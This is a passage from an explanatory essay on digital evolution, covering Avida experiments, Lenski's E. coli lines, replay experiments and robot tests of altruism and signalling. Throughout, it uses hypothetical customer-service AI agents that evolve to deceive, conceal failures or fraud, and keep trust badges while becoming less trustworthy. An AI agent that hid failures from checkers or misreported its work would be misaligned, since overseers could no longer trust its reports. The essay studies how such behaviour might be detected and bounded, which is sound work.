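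The organisms also compete for processor time. Each organism's share is proportional to the length of its genome multiplied by a score called merit. Length is included to offset the extra time that a long genome takes to copy. An organism can raise its merit by reading in strings of binary digits, performing a logic function on them and outputting the result. For example, the function NAND gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. The function EQU ("equals") gives 1 where the inputs agree and 0 where they differ. From the inputs 1100 and 1010, NAND produces 0111 and EQU produces 1001. The actual strings have 32 digits, all of which must be right, and an organism gains no further merit by repeating a function.

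Of these functions, only NAND has its own instruction, nand. An organism has to build the others by combining nand instructions with instructions that move numbers around. In the usual set of nine rewarded functions, the reward doubles with each extra nand that the shortest solution requires. NOT and NAND, which require one, multiply merit by 2. EQU requires five and multiplies it by 32. Because the rewards multiply one another, an organism that performs all nine functions receives about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

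Avida therefore combines the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. The experimenter decides which functions to reward, as a breeder would, but does not choose the parents. An organism that copies itself badly leaves no descendants, even if it computes every rewarded function perfectly.

### One copy cycle

The best-known experiment in Avida is the one that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues describe in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They started it with a hand-written ancestor of 50 instructions, of which 15 do the copying and 35 are filler with no effect. Their *Supplementary Information* prints the whole genome, which makes it possible to follow the ancestor through one cycle:

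1. It reserves memory for an offspring.
2. It finds the end of its own genome by searching for a two-instruction pattern, and sets a marker there to show where the first copied instruction should go.
3. It passes through the 35 filler instructions.
4. It marks the start of a loop.
5. It copies one instruction into the new memory.
6. It checks whether it has just copied the end pattern. If not, it returns to the start of the loop and copies the next instruction. If so, it divides, and the offspring goes onto the grid.

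The loop takes three steps for each instruction, or 150 for the whole genome. The filler takes 35 steps and the other preparations take four. The total is 189, the number that Lenski and colleagues report for the ancestor. Avida measures time in updates. Each organism executes an average of 30 instructions per update, so the ancestor reproduces about every six updates.

The experimenter sets the rate of copying errors. In this experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.25 percent chance of changing into another at random, and each copied genome had a 5 percent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 percent chance of losing one. At those rates, about four in five of the ancestor's offspring are exact copies.

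Most errors are harmful or neutral, but a few help. In one population, an early error put a second copy instruction into the loop. Each pass then copied two instructions in four steps instead of one in three, cutting the cycle from 189 steps to about 139. Lenski and colleagues record a 36 percent rise in fitness, as expected from the shorter cycle. Later errors added a third and a fourth copy instruction. Programmers call this technique unrolling the loop, and Ray reports that it evolved in Tierra too. Neither world explicitly rewarded it, but it spread because programs that copy themselves faster leave more copies.

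### What the experimenter gains

Biologists can seldom be sure that the wild populations they compare started out alike. Lenski and colleagues filled each simulated world with 3,600 copies of the same ancestral program, so later differences between worlds with the same rules could come only from chance.

The experimenter also controls chance. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a formula, and a starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence. Runs with different seeds have different mutations and deaths, so they serve as independent repetitions. Runs with the same seed, software and settings are identical, mutation by mutation. *Avida-ED Manual v.1.4* (Pennock, 2006), a guide to the classroom version of Avida, describes an option for exact repeatability, which is off by default so that runs differ as they would in nature.

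Repeating a run exactly lets other researchers check a result and lets the experimenter examine a moment that the first recording skipped. Because everything repeats, including any bugs, it adds no evidence about evolution and doesn't protect against programming mistakes. Adami recalls in *Digital Evolution* that the early team would leave Avida running overnight and find in the morning that a bug had sent evolution on a strange course.

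Repeated runs and records of descent are most useful together. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible genomes of eight instructions and found 914 that could replicate. In each of 200 runs, they put ten copies of each replicator into one world, let them compete and evolve, and traced the most abundant program at the end back to its founder. These founders came from a small region of the possible genomes.

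Experimenters can also switch off parts of the process. Dolson and Ofria (2021), in *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research*, describe turning off mutation to study ecology alone, or turning off interactions among organisms to study evolution alone. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, turned off mutation for 170 self-replicators they had found among three billion random programs. The replicators with eight instructions copied themselves perfectly, but those with 15 and 30 instructions still made errors, and most of these produced shorter offspring. Their copying procedure itself therefore had a mutation bias towards shorter genomes. With mutation on, this bias would have been hard to separate from the errors that Avida adds.

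Researchers can test mutations more completely in self-replicating programs than in animals. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, made every possible one-instruction change to a genome and tested whether each variant could still replicate. They ran each variant alone to remove the influence of competitors.

These experiments are practical because digital organisms reproduce quickly. According to Dolson and Ofria, bacteria need nearly a year to reach 2,000 generations, while most digital systems take less than an hour. In the 2003 experiment, Lenski and colleagues ran 460 populations for 15,873 generations each, counted at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. Bacteria would need about eight years to go through that many generations. Dolson and Ofria acknowledge that faster and more transparent systems are also more abstract and may lack something that matters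 in nature.

### The 2003 experiment

Darwin knew that organs as intricate as the eye were a difficulty for his theory, because they could not appear in one step. He argued that they evolved through many intermediate forms, some of which served other purposes. Biologists can rarely check this in detail, since the intermediate forms are extinct. Lenski and colleagues used the function EQU as the digital counterpart of an intricate organ. The shortest program they could write for it had 19 instructions, and no single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest of the nine functions.

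They ran 50 populations for 100,000 updates each, with rewards for all nine functions. In a second set, they withdrew the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. They ran a third set of 50 populations under the same conditions as the first, except that only EQU earned a reward.

| Functions with a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
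|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The difference between 23 out of 50 and none out of 50 would arise by chance less than once in 200 million such experiments. The EQU-only populations failed even though they produced more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each versus 12.2 million where all nine functions earned rewards. Both figures are tiny compared with the roughly 6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions.

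Withdrawing one or two rewards had a much weaker effect, if any. EQU evolved at least once under all 36 arrangements, so it did not depend on a reward for any particular simpler function or pair of them. The drop from 46 to 34 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but 50 populations are too few to rule out that each missing reward makes EQU somewhat less likely.

### Tracing the winners and breaking them

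Lenski and colleagues then took one of the 23 successful populations and traced its most abundant final program back to the ancestor. The lineage had 344 steps, counting only births in which the offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Because this lineage led to the most abundant program, helpful mutations are much more common in it than among random mutations.

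Most of the 18 harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but step 110 halved it by destroying the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms had this genotype. One of them produced the offspring that performed EQU, and fitness rose eightfold. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism to perform EQU and left the rest of the genome alone. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was necessary in that genome. They found the same dependence on a harmful step just before EQU in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU.

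Nick Barton and Willem Zuidema, then at the University of Edinburgh, found this less surprising. In *Evolution* (2003), they point out that harmful mutations can persist by drift in a population of 3,600, and that without sex a harmful mutation stays attached to any helpful one that follows it. They roughly estimate that a mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s survives for about 1/s generations, so if the mutation that rescues it arises at rate μ per generation, such pairs succeed only about μ/s times as often as single helpful mutations.

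In Avida, a particular replacement at a particular site happens about once in 10,000 copies. A helpful pair of mutations in which the first halves fitness is therefore about 5,000 times rarer than a single helpful mutation, but a population that produces millions of genotypes can still produce the pair. If the mutation rate were one in a billion, the pair would be 500 million times rarer than the single mutation. Harmful first mutations may therefore matter much less in the evolution of most living things than they did in Avida. In AI systems that rewrite themselves, one revision can make both changes at once, so this calculation, which assumes separate mutations, does not apply.

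Lenski and colleagues next took the first program that performed EQU and replaced its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU, and 22 of those instructions were also necessary for simpler functions. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor. The other 27 had evolved, 26 of them before any organism in the line performed EQU. Selection had largely kept the parts of the mechanism for other uses before the final mutation completed it.

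This method can miss instructions that have a backup. In one of the other populations, it found only 17 necessary instructions, fewer than in the shortest hand-written program. That genome was partly redundant, so removing one instruction did not always reveal its role. The counts, which ranged from 17 to 43 across the 23 populations, are therefore minimums.

### The objection that the rewards built the answer in

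Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by studying EQU, a function that organisms could build from other useful functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions brought no reward.

The reply answers the suspicion that the rewards contained the solution, because Avida checks only a program's output, and the 23 populations reached the right output in different ways. The first programs to perform EQU had between 49 and 356 instructions, and EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to appear. The immediate parents of these programs performed between four and eight of the eight simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one parent.

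The experimenters built a path to complex functions into Avida by rewarding each function according to its difficulty, so the experiment does not explain why a world would contain such a path. Barton and Zuidema argue that the crucial issue in the evolution of complexity is which variants a population can reach and how fit they are. In Avida, the instruction set and the table of rewards largely determine both. The control condition shows that the rewarded intermediate steps mattered in Avida, but it can't show how common such steps are in other worlds.

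None of the 50 control populations evolved EQU, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, so EQU may be rare rather than impossible without intermediate rewards. Lenski and colleagues also did not test populations with more than two but fewer than eight rewards missing, so their results don't show how many intermediate rewards a population can do without.

The mechanism is also uncertain. The EQU-only populations tended to have smaller genomes, whereas in the successful populations genomes usually grew before EQU appeared. Some of the EQU-only populations may have failed because they lacked both room for a long program and useful parts to build it from. Running both conditions with a fixed genome length would separate the two explanations. The main causal claim doesn't depend on the answer, because the experimenters changed only the rewards. Withdrawing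 the rewards for simpler functions greatly reduced the chance that EQU would evolve in Avida, at these mutation rates and with this ancestor.

The same design could test predictions about deception. A customer-service agent that conceals its failures well has to notice that it failed, work out what the checker looks at and write a believable report. Each of these skills also helps an honest agent, so selection could produce all of them before any agent deceives anyone. An experimenter could reward the separate skills in one set of runs and withhold those rewards in another. If concealment evolved only in the first set, that would show that the rewards were a cause. Finding out whether customers and companies reward the same skills would still require studying markets.

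The choice of ancestor also limits the result. To test whether Avida's usual hand-written ancestors are typical, LaBar and colleagues evolved 58 randomly found replicators, each 15 instructions long. They ran ten populations from each replicator and rewarded all nine logic functions. All 58 evolved a logic function in at least one population. A hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst, evolving functions in only one of ten populations. When C G and colleagues evolved their 914 smallest replicators separately, the replicators fell into two families with different copying mechanisms, and only one family evolved any logic functions. An experimenter who started every run from the other family could have repeated the experiment hundreds of times and wrongly concluded that digital organisms do not evolve logic functions.

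## Replaying evolution from a saved state

The programs that C G and colleagues evolved could acquire logic functions only if they descended from certain replicators. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould believed that all of life's evolution depends on its past in this way. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. He expected a living world utterly unlike ours and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, even in a million replays. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, disagreed. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he argued that evolution can take many routes but leads to few outcomes, because living things so often evolve the same adaptations.

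The same disagreement matters for forecasts about AI. If Conway Morris is right, someone who knows what a market rewards can predict whether its agents will become deceptive. If Gould is right, the same rewards could produce deceptive agents in one population and honest ones in another, so a forecaster can only estimate the probability of each outcome.

The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould put his question in two ways. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) explain the difference in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. In one version, evolution restarts from identical conditions, and the question is whether chance produces a different outcome. In the other, the starting conditions differ slightly, and the question is how much the outcome depends on that difference.

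Fossils record a single run of evolution, and species that evolved the same feature separately had different ancestors and lived in different places, so neither can answer Gould's question directly. He concluded that "we can't possibly perform the experiment". We still can't rerun evolution on a whole planet, but biologists can freeze bacteria and revive them years later, and programmers can save a digital population to disk.

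### Restarting with the same seed or a new one

Restarting a saved digital population with its old seed reproduces the original run exactly, so it can't answer Gould's question. To answer it, the experimenter restarts from the same saved state with a different seed each time, which makes each restart a replicate run.

One experiment can use both kinds of restart. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) suggests first running many populations while recording little, to save storage. The experimenter then picks the interesting populations and reruns them with their original seeds, which reproduces them exactly, this time recording everything. Finally, the experimenter starts replays from the recorded states with new seeds.

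They recommend saving the complete state of the population, including each individual's position if that matters. Restarting from one typical individual takes fewer resources but can bias the results, especially where individuals affect one another. For the customer-service agents, a complete state would include every prompt, the contents of the agents' memory and the cases still waiting.

### Adaptation, chance and history

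In 1995, Travisano and colleagues devised an experiment to measure how much selection, chance and history each contribute to an evolutionary outcome. They began with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that had evolved separately from one ancestor for 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose. They took one clone from each population, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

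*How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) defines the three contributions. Adaptation is the change in the average across all populations during the second phase. Chance is the variation among populations that had the same founder and the same conditions. History is the variation among groups with different founders.

Suppose an experimenter takes three populations of customer-service agents that evolved separately, starts three new populations from each, and moves all nine to a company with a different complaints system. The table shows the percentage of deceptive agents.

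| Founding population | At the start | At the end, in three runs | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 52, 60, 68 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 55, 60, 65 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 61, 66, 71 | 66 |

The overall average rises from 30 to 62 percent, so adaptation contributes 32 points. Runs with the same founder differ by up to 16 points, and these gaps are due to chance. The founders differed by up to 40 points at the start, but the averages of the runs descended from them differ by only 6 at the end. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points between averages of three runs that vary this much, so there is no sign that history still matters.

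"Adaptation" is too strong a word for this measure, which counts any systematic change, including change caused by mutation bias. The experimenter therefore still needs a neutral control.

The bacterial clones differed greatly in fitness when they first encountered maltose, but 1,000 generations of selection removed most of the difference. Bundy and colleagues report that later experiments with yeast, other microbes and digital organisms had mostly similar results. Adaptation dominates traits under strong selection, while chance and history matter more for traits that selection hardly affects. A forecaster who knows only what a company rewards should therefore be more confident about agents' scores than about habits that don't affect those scores.

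*Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) applied the idea to digital organisms by moving populations adapted to one environment into another. Adaptation contributed most when the two environments were very different. When they were similar, populations adapted more slowly and history mattered more. Populations soon lost computations that the new environment did not reward. Populations that had evolved few computational abilities in the old environment failed to acquire them in the new one.

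Bundy and colleagues asked whether a longer history is harder to overcome. They evolved ten populations in Avida for 500,000 updates, or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. They took the most abundant genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, which gave them 30 founders. Each founder started ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. One environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

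When only the new functions earned rewards, adaptation mattered more than history, even for the populations with the longest history. When the old functions still earned rewards, history mattered as much as adaptation to the fitness of those populations. One likely reason is that populations that had acquired more of the old functions could still benefit from them, and so kept their lead. These experiments can't establish whether AI agents behave similarly, but if they do, habits from one job will persist most strongly in similar jobs.

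A population can also lose a feature and evolve it again. In 2008, Yedid, Ofria and Lenski took communities of digital organisms that had lost the function EQU in a mass extinction and restarted evolution from the survivors. Both chance and selection affected whether EQU returned. Programs that regained it often reused much of the old mechanism, though the amount varied widely. Removing a behaviour from a population may therefore leave parts from which it can evolve again. If a company deleted every prompt that produced false reports, the remaining prompts might still contain instructions that the deleted ones had relied on.

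### Lenski's bacteria and the citrate eaters

The 12 populations that Travisano and colleagues sampled belong to an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 from a single cell. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask. They freeze a sample every 500 generations so that they can later revive earlier stages of each population. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

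All 12 populations evolved faster growth, higher fitness and larger cells. Beneficial mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same position. The populations differ more when researchers test them on other foods. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that populations that perform equally well where they evolved often perform differently in other environments. A developer who evolved 12 populations of agents to the same test score could not assume that they would behave alike in another setting.

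The growth medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that more than 30,000 generations passed before any population could use it, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. Citrate users appeared in one population shortly before generation 31,500, and that population later grew several-fold. None of the other 11 had evolved the ability by 2018.

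Citrate use might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. A replay can distinguish between these explanations. If a single rare mutation was enough, populations restarted from early and late samples should be equally likely to evolve citrate use. If earlier mutations were necessary, populations restarted from late samples should be more likely to evolve it.

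Zachary Blount and his colleagues restarted the population from 16 points in its history, in thousands of replays. Blount (2011) reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. The ability to use citrate evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. To biologists, a potentiating event is a change that makes a later outcome more likely, and potentiation is the likelihood of that outcome from a given state.

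The change made mutations to citrate use more frequent without making the cells highly mutable in general. A general rise in the mutation rate could have produced the same pattern, and half of Lenski's populations did evolve much higher rates, but the original paper ruled out this explanation. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) reprints the relevant passage.

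Blount then sequenced 29 samples. The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a silent gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The first cells with this duplication used citrate only weakly, and extra copies later improved their ability to use it.

The benefit of citrate use to the bacteria also changed over time. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that weak citrate use would have slightly benefited the ancestor. But early on, mutations that improved growth on glucose spread so quickly that a rare citrate user could not compete. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful, and later mutations made it slightly beneficial again. By then competition had slowed, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

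Other researchers have since obtained citrate users by selecting for the ability intensely and for a long time. The trait's rarity therefore depended on the conditions in Lenski's flasks. Likewise, if a harmful behaviour were rare in a test of AI agents, researchers would still know little about how often it would occur if somebody rewarded it more strongly.

Replays can also explain why one lineage beats another. In another of Lenski's populations, the lineage that eventually won had lower fitness early on than the lineage it displaced. Researchers restarted evolution from early samples of both and found that the eventual winners prevailed because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. This is a physical example of a possibility in Harris's model, where a program with lower present fitness can have the more successful line of descent.

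### Locating the moment when success became likely

An experimenter working on a computer can find the exact generation of a potentiating event, while a biologist with frozen samples taken every 500 generations can only narrow it down to a stretch of history. Ferguson and Lalejini demonstrated this with programs that had to classify a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Each population contained 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the share of 100 training examples it classified correctly. It counted as a solution if it classified all 100 correctly, along with 1,000 examples not used during evolution.

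They proceeded in five steps:

1. They chose perfect classification as the outcome and ran 1,000 populations from random starting programs. Three succeeded. More than half, 529, reached a best score of exactly 75 percent and got stuck there.
2. They reproduced the three successful runs with their original seeds and saved the whole population at every generation until the solution appeared, at generations 75, 120 and 172.
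3. They restarted evolution 100 times from each saved generation, with a new seed each time. A replay from generation 50 ran for 150 more generations, so every history had the same total length.
4. They recorded whether each replay found a solution. The percentage that did is the potentiation of that generation.
5. They looked for generations at which this percentage changed sharply.

In the first population, the best score rose from 48 to 75 percent at generation 28, but potentiation did not increase substantially. At generation 39, potentiation jumped from 1 to 40 percent while the best score stayed at 75, so someone tracking only the scores would have noticed the earlier change and missed this one. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, although the original population took another 18 generations to find its solution.

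The second population's potentiation rose from 5 to 62 percent at generation 93, when its best score rose by one point. In the third population, potentiation sometimes fell as the population evolved. That population reached a score of 99 percent and stalled until an event in generation 170 made a solution likely and also produced one.

Two mutations occurred in the second population's main lineage at the critical generation, and either or both could have been the cause. To test them separately, Ferguson and Lalejini propose building two versions of the program, each with only one of the mutations, and replaying evolution from each, which they call an engineered replay. The first population's main lineage did not change at its critical generation, so the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in other members of the population or in which programs happened to reproduce.

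A potentiating event can itself be harmful. In an earlier Avida study that Ferguson and Lalejini describe, one harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving associative learning by 64 percentage points. It occurred 26 steps before the mutation that completed the ability.

This demonstration took more than 36,000 replays. In slower systems, an experimenter can replay from a few widely spaced points, find the interval with the largest change, and then replay from more points within it. This takes less computation but can miss a rise that soon reverses. Nobody yet knows whether a potentiating event in one population is a useful warning sign in another. The three successful populations here each followed a different course, which gives little reason to expect a common sign.

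### What an unseen outcome allows

A replay experiment predicts a distribution of outcomes. For example, 62 percent of populations restarted from a given state might solve the problem, while 38 percent might not. An experimenter who reports only the usual outcome leaves out the unusual ones, which matter most when one of them would be harmful.

The harder case is an outcome that no run produced. If a behaviour evolves in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)^n. With ten runs and a frequency of 26 percent, that chance is 0.74^10, or about 5 percent, and it is lower for any higher frequency. So if none of ten runs produces a behaviour, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its frequency is 26 percent. In general, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n.

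| Runs, none with the behaviour | Upper bound on its frequency | Chance of missing a behaviour that evolves in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | below 0.01% |

The bound is not an estimate of the true frequency, which may be zero. But with the number of runs most experimenters can do, it is hard to tell a frequency of zero from one of 1 percent. Ferguson and Lalejini warn that a measured potentiation of 0 percent may not be a true zero. Solutions evolved in 3 of their 1,000 initial populations. If the true frequency is 0.3 percent, an experimenter who ran only 100 populations would have had a 74 percent chance of seeing no solutions, and might have concluded that the system could not solve the problem.

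The calculation assumes that the experimenter always recognises the behaviour. If a test detects deception in only half of the populations where deception evolves, the bound after 100 runs with no detection doubles to about 6 percent.

It also assumes that the runs are independent samples of everything that could vary. Suppose an experimenter replays each of ten founding populations 100 times and never sees deception. If deception can evolve from only one founding population in five, there is still an 11 percent chance that none of the ten could produce it, despite the 1,000 runs. The experimenter can reduce that chance only by adding new founding populations, not by replaying the same ones more often.

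Finally, the bound applies only to runs of the same length. After 30,000 generations, none of Lenski's 12 populations had evolved citrate use, which gives an upper bound of 22 percent on a population's chance of doing so within that time. It gives no bound for later generations, when one population did evolve it.

For a mild fault, 100 clean runs may be reassuring enough. But suppose the behaviour is concealing fraud, and 1,000 companies each let a population of agents evolve under the tested conditions. With a bound of 3 percent, the behaviour could still evolve in 30 of those companies. Reducing the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. Ferguson and Lalejini ran more replays than that with tiny programs, but doing so with language-model agents would usually be too expensive.

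An experimenter can instead try to provoke the outcome, by rewarding it strongly or by starting from an engineered state that already has some of its parts. If the outcome evolves, the experimenter knows that it is possible and has a history to replay, which ordinary runs where it never appears can't provide. But how often it evolves under provocation doesn't show how often it would evolve in normal use. To estimate that, the experimenter would still have to run the ordinary conditions many times.

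## Evolved robots and tests of altruism and deception

Hendrycks argued that altruism evolves only in limited situations. Long before that, between 2007 and 2011, biologists and engineers in Lausanne tested the idea on small simulated robots that competed for food and could help or mislead one another. A neural network with about 30 connections controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the strength of each connection. The researchers controlled which robots lived together and which ones reproduced, and recorded what evolved.

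Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another individual's. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* distinguishes altruism from cooperation, which benefits both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the extreme case of sterile worker ants, which spend their lives helping the queen to reproduce.

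### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton explained in 1964 how altruism can evolve. Helping spreads when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to be partnered with a helper.

Suppose the customer-service agents work in pairs, and 20 percent of them have a prompt to help their partner. An agent that neither gives nor receives help leaves 2 copies on average. Helping reduces the helper's copies by 1 and increases the partner's by 3. If the company pairs agents at random, helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to have a helpful partner, so helpers leave 1 fewer copy on average than non-helpers and their prompt dies out.

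Now suppose the company tends to pair agents with the same prompt, so that 60 percent of helpers have a helper as a partner. Only 10 percent of non-helpers then have a helper as a partner. On average, a helper leaves 2 − 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 copies and a non-helper leaves 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3, so helping spreads. Relatedness is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, more than the cost of 1. If only 40 percent of helpers had a helper as a partner, relatedness would be 0.25 and helping would decline.

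The rule is hard to test on animals because a test requires measuring all three quantities. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) used years of field data to show that helping at other birds' nests reduces a bird's survival. They note that there have been relatively few tests of the rule.

Researchers also disagree about what a test of Hamilton's rule would prove. As van Veelen, Allen and colleagues explain in *Inclusive Fitness*, the rule's generality depends on how one defines costs and benefits. If they are estimated by statistical regression, the rule always gives the right direction of selection, so no experiment could refute it. Some biologists want to drop inclusive fitness, the wider theory behind the rule, from textbooks. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that the supposed failures rest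 on misunderstandings. An experiment can avoid part of this dispute by fixing the costs and benefits before evolution starts.

### Robots that could share their food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with groups of eight simulated robots. Each group had eight food items in an arena 50 centimetres square, and a robot earned a reward by pushing an item to the white wall. Two outputs of the robot's neural network drove its wheels, and a third determined whether it kept the reward or gave it to the other seven to split equally. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.25, for example, a robot that shared gave up 1 point and the other seven split 4.

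Waibel and colleagues set the relatedness within each group of robots by cloning. A group of eight copies of one robot has a relatedness of 1, a group of eight robots picked at random has a relatedness of 0, and a group of one robot and seven copies of another averages about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios and evolved 20 populations under each combination. Each of the 500 populations contained 1,600 robots, started with random genes and evolved for 500 generations.

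| Relatedness (r) compared with cost/benefit (c/b) | Share of food items that robots shared at the end | Standardised variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| r greater than c/b | Close to 100% | 0.018 |
| r equal to c/b | About 50%, as at the start | 0.204 |
| r less than c/b | Close to 0% | 0.015 |

At every ratio tested, the switch from selfishness to altruism came where Hamilton's rule predicts it. In the middle row, where relatedness equals the ratio, sharing neither helps nor harms a robot's genes, so only drift and mutation bias can change how common it is. Populations diverged, as the large variance shows, but their average stayed near 50 percent. This row therefore serves as a neutral control, and it gives no sign that mutation alone pushed the robots towards selfishness.

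The result is less surprising because the scoring rule already contained the costs and benefits, and the benefits simply added up. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that in nature the value of help often depends on what others are doing. But they could not know in advance whether Hamilton's rule would hold for robots with complicated genetics, because its usual derivations assume that mutations have small, independent effects. The rule still predicted the outcome in two treatments where over 40 percent of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and where the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in almost 60 percent of cases.

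The design also favoured altruism because robots helped members of their own group but competed for reproduction with the whole population. They therefore largely avoided the competition between neighbouring relatives in Taylor's model. A market in which copies of the same agent compete for the same customers would be closer to Taylor's model than to this experiment.

The researchers gave the robots an output for sharing, so the robots did not have to evolve a way to share. In an earlier experiment, altruism had to come from how the robots moved. A robot could push a small token alone and earn 1 point, or join another robot to push a large token that earned 1 point for every member of the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones at the expense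 of their own scores.

Unrelated robots may even evolve to avoid helping each other. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes robots without memory that foraged in pairs for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often. In all ten populations of unrelated pairs, the robots became efficient foragers but rarely helped. They helped less often than they would have by accident if they could not see their partner.

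### Altruism among Avida's programs

Like the robots, Avida's self-copying programs can help their relatives. Goings and colleagues (2004), in *Kin-Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*, modelled their experiment on bacteria that burst and release a toxin that kills unrelated competitors. A program could kill unrelated programs nearby, but only by destroying itself. Programs evolved to sacrifice themselves, and did so more often when relatives lived near them than when the experimenters mixed the population. A program that destroys itself leaves no further offspring, but its death makes room for relatives that carry the same instructions.

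Clune and colleagues (2011), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, asked how an altruist should choose whom to help. Hamilton's reasoning implies that selection should favour whichever method best identifies carriers of the altruist's own genes. This is difficult to test on animals because biologists cannot easily give a population that helps its kin a new ability to detect genetic similarity (MSUToday, *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*). In Avida, experimenters can add that ability.

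Three methods of choosing whom to help competed with one another. Programs could help their family, any program with a sufficiently similar genome, or programs that carried the altruism gene itself. Biologists call the third method a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available. Programs that had helped their kin stopped doing so when they could identify genetic similarity directly.

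When all the altruists carried the same green beard mark, the amount of help did not increase over time, because a program could help less and still show the mark. Help increased stably only when a mutation that changed how much a program helped also changed its mark. A badge that identifies trustworthy AI agents would have the same problem if agents could keep it while becoming less trustworthy.

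### Honest and misleading lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave robots a blue light they could use as a signal, which made deception possible. Ten robots searched a three-metre by three-metre arena that contained food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points at the poison. Using the blue light did not directly reduce a robot's score, but only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

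The experiment compared four treatments. The ten robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated, and the researchers bred either from the best 20 percent of individual robots or from all the robots in the best 20 percent of colonies. They evolved 20 populations of 100 colonies under each treatment for 500 generations. For comparison, they also evolved populations with the lights disabled.

| Colony members | Researchers bred from | Signals that evolved | Foraging compared with no lights |
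|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Honest, near food or near poison | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Honest, with weaker poison signals | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Honest, with weaker poison signals | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading, away from food | Worse |

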